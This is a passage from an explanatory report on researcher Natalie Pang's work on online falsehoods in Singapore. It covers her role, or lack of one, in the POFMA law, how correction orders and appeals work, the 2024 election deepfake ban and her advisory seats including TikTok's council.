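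Most of the evidence on that point comes from elsewhere. Kuru and colleagues cite an experiment from India in which simple corrections in hypothetical WhatsApp groups substantially reduced belief in false claims. This supports Pang's advice to post facts in the group, but the experiment did not test real family groups, where correcting a relative can strain the relationship. Ng and Neyazi cite research finding that, in public health crises, governments and news media debunk false information more successfully than peers do. This counts against Pang's view that civic action is often the most effective response, unless the peer passes on the official statement, as the niece does.

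The last phase of the IPS study was an experiment with more than 1,000 respondents that tested ways of teaching people to check information, according to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Study on Singaporeans and False Information Phase 2 and Phase 3*. It did not test ways of correcting a relative. The Singapore surveys and interviews on correction are also several years old, since the researchers had finished collecting their data by the end of 2020.

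When someone corrects the aunt in a private message, the other relatives learn that the list was wrong only if she tells them. Ng and Neyazi's participants said that they usually corrected themselves after sending something false, partly because they expected to be found out and thought that refusing to admit a mistake would look worse. The researchers suspect that some participants overstated this to make a good impression. The participants were all in their twenties, and an aunt who runs the family chat may feel that she has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

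## What part did her work play in Singapore's policy on online falsehoods?

There is no record that Pang helped make POFMA, the 2019 law that lets Singapore's ministers order corrections to false statements online. She did not testify at the hearings that led to it, and no published submission is in her name. Her known contribution to the debate came afterwards, in her 2020 essay on WhatsApp, which covers the law in half a sentence. She also sits on several advisory bodies, including one at TikTok, but her advice to them is not known.

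### From the Green Paper to POFMA

In January 2018 the government presented a Green Paper (a discussion document) on the challenges of deliberate online falsehoods. Parliament then appointed a Select Committee of ten members, including the law and home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, and the opposition MP Pritam Singh. The committee held eight days of hearings that March. According to Parliament's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*, the committee considered 169 written submissions, heard 65 individuals and organisations, and made its decisions unanimously.

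The committee submitted its report on 19 September 2018. The next day the government accepted its approach (Singapore Ministry of Law, *Government Accepts In-Principle Select Committee’s Recommendation For Multi-Pronged Response*, 2018). Parliament passed POFMA in May 2019.

Many of the committee's 22 recommendations dealt with school teaching, journalism, trust between communities and a media-run fact-checking coalition, rather than new powers. But the committee thought these measures "necessary but insufficient", because false claims travel faster than corrections. It cited an MIT study in which falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than the truth, and a University at Buffalo study in which fewer than 20% of users who had shared or liked a false tweet corrected it after it was debunked. It wanted powers that could stop a falsehood going viral within hours.

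Those studies are about users abroad. To judge the threat to Singapore, the committee relied partly on evidence it heard in private, which outsiders cannot assess. Soon and Goh (2018) were less alarmed in *Written Representation on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*. They distinguished "low breach" falsehoods, which cause anxiety or inconvenience, from "high breach" ones, which are coordinated efforts to disrupt democracy or divide society. They knew of no publicly recorded high-breach case in Singapore.

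### How a correction order works

Under POFMA, a minister can order a correction when someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks correcting it is in the public interest. Suppose a Facebook page reports that a mall has closed because of an infection, and the health minister decides this is false and orders a correction. The page's owner must add a notice saying that the post contains a false statement. The post stays up, so readers can see both. Other orders can require the owner to take the post down, or a platform to show the correction to its users.

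An owner who believes the mall did close must first ask the minister to cancel the order, and can appeal to the High Court if the minister refuses. The owner has to comply until the court sets the order aside, which it can do if, for example, the statement was true or only an opinion.

Under POFMA, a minister can send a correction order to someone who had every reason to believe the claim, despite the word "deliberate" in the committee's name. The law can therefore apply to the well-meaning sharers whom Pang studies, although a correction notice is much milder than a prosecution. Soon and Goh had wanted legal action to focus on people who spread falsehoods knowingly, and to leave out those who pass them on by mistake.

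Falsehoods in private chats are harder to reach. The committee wanted the new powers to cover both closed and open platforms, while respecting the privacy of personal messages with limited circulation. Soon and Goh thought a law was unlikely to be effective against falsehoods that start and circulate on WhatsApp or Telegram. If the rumour about the mall appears only in a family chat, the minister may never hear of it, and a relative has to correct it.

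### The objection that ministers decide first

Critics objected mainly to who would decide what was false. When the committee's report came out, Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch told AFP that the government had "a very biased idea of what is a 'falsehood'" (*Singapore committee proposes new govt powers to tackle ‘fake news’*, 2018). According to Singapore Management University (2018), Eugene Tan, a law professor who had testified, argued that severe powers needed judicial oversight, partly because a government can itself spread disinformation.

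Seah Kian Peng, a member of the committee, had voiced a similar worry before the hearings began. Soon and Goh quote him as warning that heavy-handed legislation might backfire on a government "acting as judge, jury and executioner". They also report Shanmugam's answer that action against falsehoods would allow free speech to flourish.

The right of appeal partly answers the objection because a court can overrule the minister. But the government's case for the law depends on acting within hours, and a court takes longer. If the minister is wrong about the mall, most readers will have seen the official correction and moved on before a judge hears the appeal. Requiring a judge's approval first would reduce that risk but give a real falsehood more time to spread.

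As a middle way, Soon and Goh proposed that the government strengthen existing laws instead of writing a new one, and consult an independent, non-partisan panel when people disagreed about the harm or the right response. They also proposed five criteria for legal action: the content, its context, who communicated it, their intent, and the consequences.

Soon and Goh tried the tests on the case of a man who had doctored a newspaper headline about a court case, changing "outdated law" to "PAP lawyer" (the PAP is the governing party). The change could have shaken confidence in the courts, but the man acted alone, out of anger at the verdict, and quickly apologised. They concluded that the case did not warrant legal action. Parliament instead chose a new law that lets ministers make the first decision on whether to act against a falsehood.

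### Pang's absence from the record

Pang is not in the Parliament of Singapore's list of witnesses or its list of published written submissions, which are numbered up to 170. Three submissions are anonymous and three numbers are missing. Paper No. 69 came from a roundtable that included NUS, Facebook, Twitter and several media organisations, but the list names no individual participants. Pang may have taken part, though nothing indicates that she did. According to the Parliament of Singapore's *Summary of Evidence* (2018), she was also not a witness in the two private sessions on 16 March, when Gulizar Haciyakupoglu and Damien Cheong gave evidence.

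Many researchers in her field did testify before the committee. Soon and Goh were the first witnesses, and Elmie Nekmat, then an assistant professor in Pang's department, appeared two days later. The committee also heard from Alton Chua and Liew Kai Khiun of NTU's communication school, and from the media scholars Cherian George and Lim Sun Sun.

No policy document is known to cite Pang's work. Soon and Goh's submission has more than 170 footnotes, and none cites her. They argue that people judge a message largely by the friend who passed it on, citing 2011 research by Kang and colleagues. Pang later made a similar point about WhatsApp. The findings in the committee's executive summary do not mention her either. The full report and the parliamentary debates are much longer, so they may still cite her.

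This is partly because only one of her four works on false information, the study of the Little India riot, had come out before Parliament passed POFMA.

The riot study would have been relevant because it showed that people who contradicted false reports were not always prominent users. The committee could have taken this as support for its own recommendation to back "ground-up" public education, meaning efforts that citizens start themselves. But it could equally have taken the finding as a reason for the law, since corrections from little-known accounts may not reach many people, and the study doesn't show which interpretation is right.

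### Her own view of the law

In her 2020 essay, Pang acknowledges that the government had used POFMA "to blunt the effects of misinformation", but says that civic action on the spot is often the most effective. She focuses on what members of the public can do, and calls the fight against hate, falsehoods and panic "a civic cause". She neither opposes the law nor defends it much, and she does not discuss ministers' powers, appeals or the risk of censorship.

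She gives examples of such action, though not all are about false information. In February 2020 people from a group called A Good Space started an online spreadsheet where others could offer help and call for volunteers. Users of WhatsApp, Twitter, Instagram and Facebook also questioned the intentions behind messages about the outbreak. The word "effective" implies that their action worked better than an official correction, but the examples show only that people were willing to act.

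The committee had already made some of the same points as Pang. It praised citizens' groups that teach the public about falsehoods, and urged organisations that promote social cohesion to help dispel divisive rumours. Pang differs mainly in emphasis. The committee considered such efforts insufficient without new powers, while she often ranks them above the law.

The appendix to Soon and Goh's submission describes 12 cases of online falsehoods in Singapore and how each one ended, which allows a rough check of her claim. Ordinary users did much of the debunking in two of them. In 2016 a website reported that the top floors of a housing block in Punggol had collapsed. Residents explained on Facebook that the photograph showed an optical illusion, and the editors removed the article within 20 minutes of publishing it, though police and civil defence officers had already been sent to the scene.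 In 2017 a video supposedly showed an explosion at a waste plant in Tuas. Viewers pointed out that the sun was too high for 6 am and that the same footage had been on YouTube since 2015.

In most of the other cases, officials, companies or news organisations did more to correct the false claims. The government used a website to deny a rumour about what happens to people's retirement savings when they die. The food authority tested a brand of rice that was said to be plastic and found it authentic. An ordinary user could not easily have done either. Civic action seems to work best when people nearby can see for themselves that a claim is false, and less well when checking it requires laboratory tests or knowledge of government rules.

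These 12 cases are not a fair sample, since all of them drew enough attention to reach the news. A rumour that a niece stopped in the family chat would not have been included. The appendix also has little information on how many people changed their minds. Pang may be right to say "often" about small private rumours, but there is little evidence for it.

### Deepfakes and AI-made falsehoods

Singapore added a law against election deepfakes in 2024. It bans publishing realistic manipulated content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. According to Chin (2024), in *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*, the ban runs from when the writ of election is issued until polling closes, and the Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order corrections.

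Chin quoted four analysts, but not Pang. One of them, Carol Soon, called the bill "surgical" because it defined both the offence and the period narrowly. By comparison, South Korea bans AI-generated campaign videos for 90 days before an election, as Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of the Singapore bill, noted in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*. Soon also warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake.

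Pang is not known to have commented on the bill. Her only known remarks on AI-made falsehoods are brief mentions in her 2026 work on elections and internet culture, and they take no position on regulation. The government has told Parliament that POFMA already allows it to correct falsehoods made with AI (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media campaigns that target Singapore*).

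### Her advisory roles

Pang may have influenced policy more through committees than through citations of her research. An NUS profile lists her as a member of TikTok's Safety Advisory Council, UNESCO's Inclusive Policy Lab and, in Singapore, the Media Literacy Council and the Films Appeal Committee. The profile gives no dates for these roles.

The Media Literacy Council is the Singapore body on that list closest to the subject. According to Soon and Goh, by early 2018 it was producing articles and videos about fake news for the public and had designed a course module for older people. It also took part in the roundtable that led to Paper No. 69 and made a submission. It is unclear when Pang joined the council, so none of this work can be credited to her.

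She also has a profile at Poynter, the American journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network. The profile, *Natalie Pang Lee San*, is a short biography from when she was deputy head of her department. It describes no role at either organisation, so it is not evidence that she has checked facts or set standards for fact-checkers. She is also not known to have written a report on false information for a public agency or a technology company.

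The TikTok role matters more now than it would have in 2018. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported in July that about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia had drawn more than 3 million views. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reported that the network had at least 30 accounts, which reused the same scripts, voices and AI-generated faces so that one producer could look like many people. The videos had been appearing since October 2025. TikTok shut down two sample accounts after CNA gave it information about them.

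An outside adviser to TikTok could ask why the company's systems had not caught the network earlier, and might see data that other researchers cannot. But she might also hesitate to criticise the company in public, or have to keep what she learns confidential. Pang's seats on Singapore's public bodies raise a milder version of this problem when she writes about a government law. There is no sign that these ties have changed her conclusions, and her main studies of false information are about Twitter and WhatsApp, not TikTok. The most direct conflict of interest came earlier, when Facebook paid for her interviews about family chats on an app it owns.
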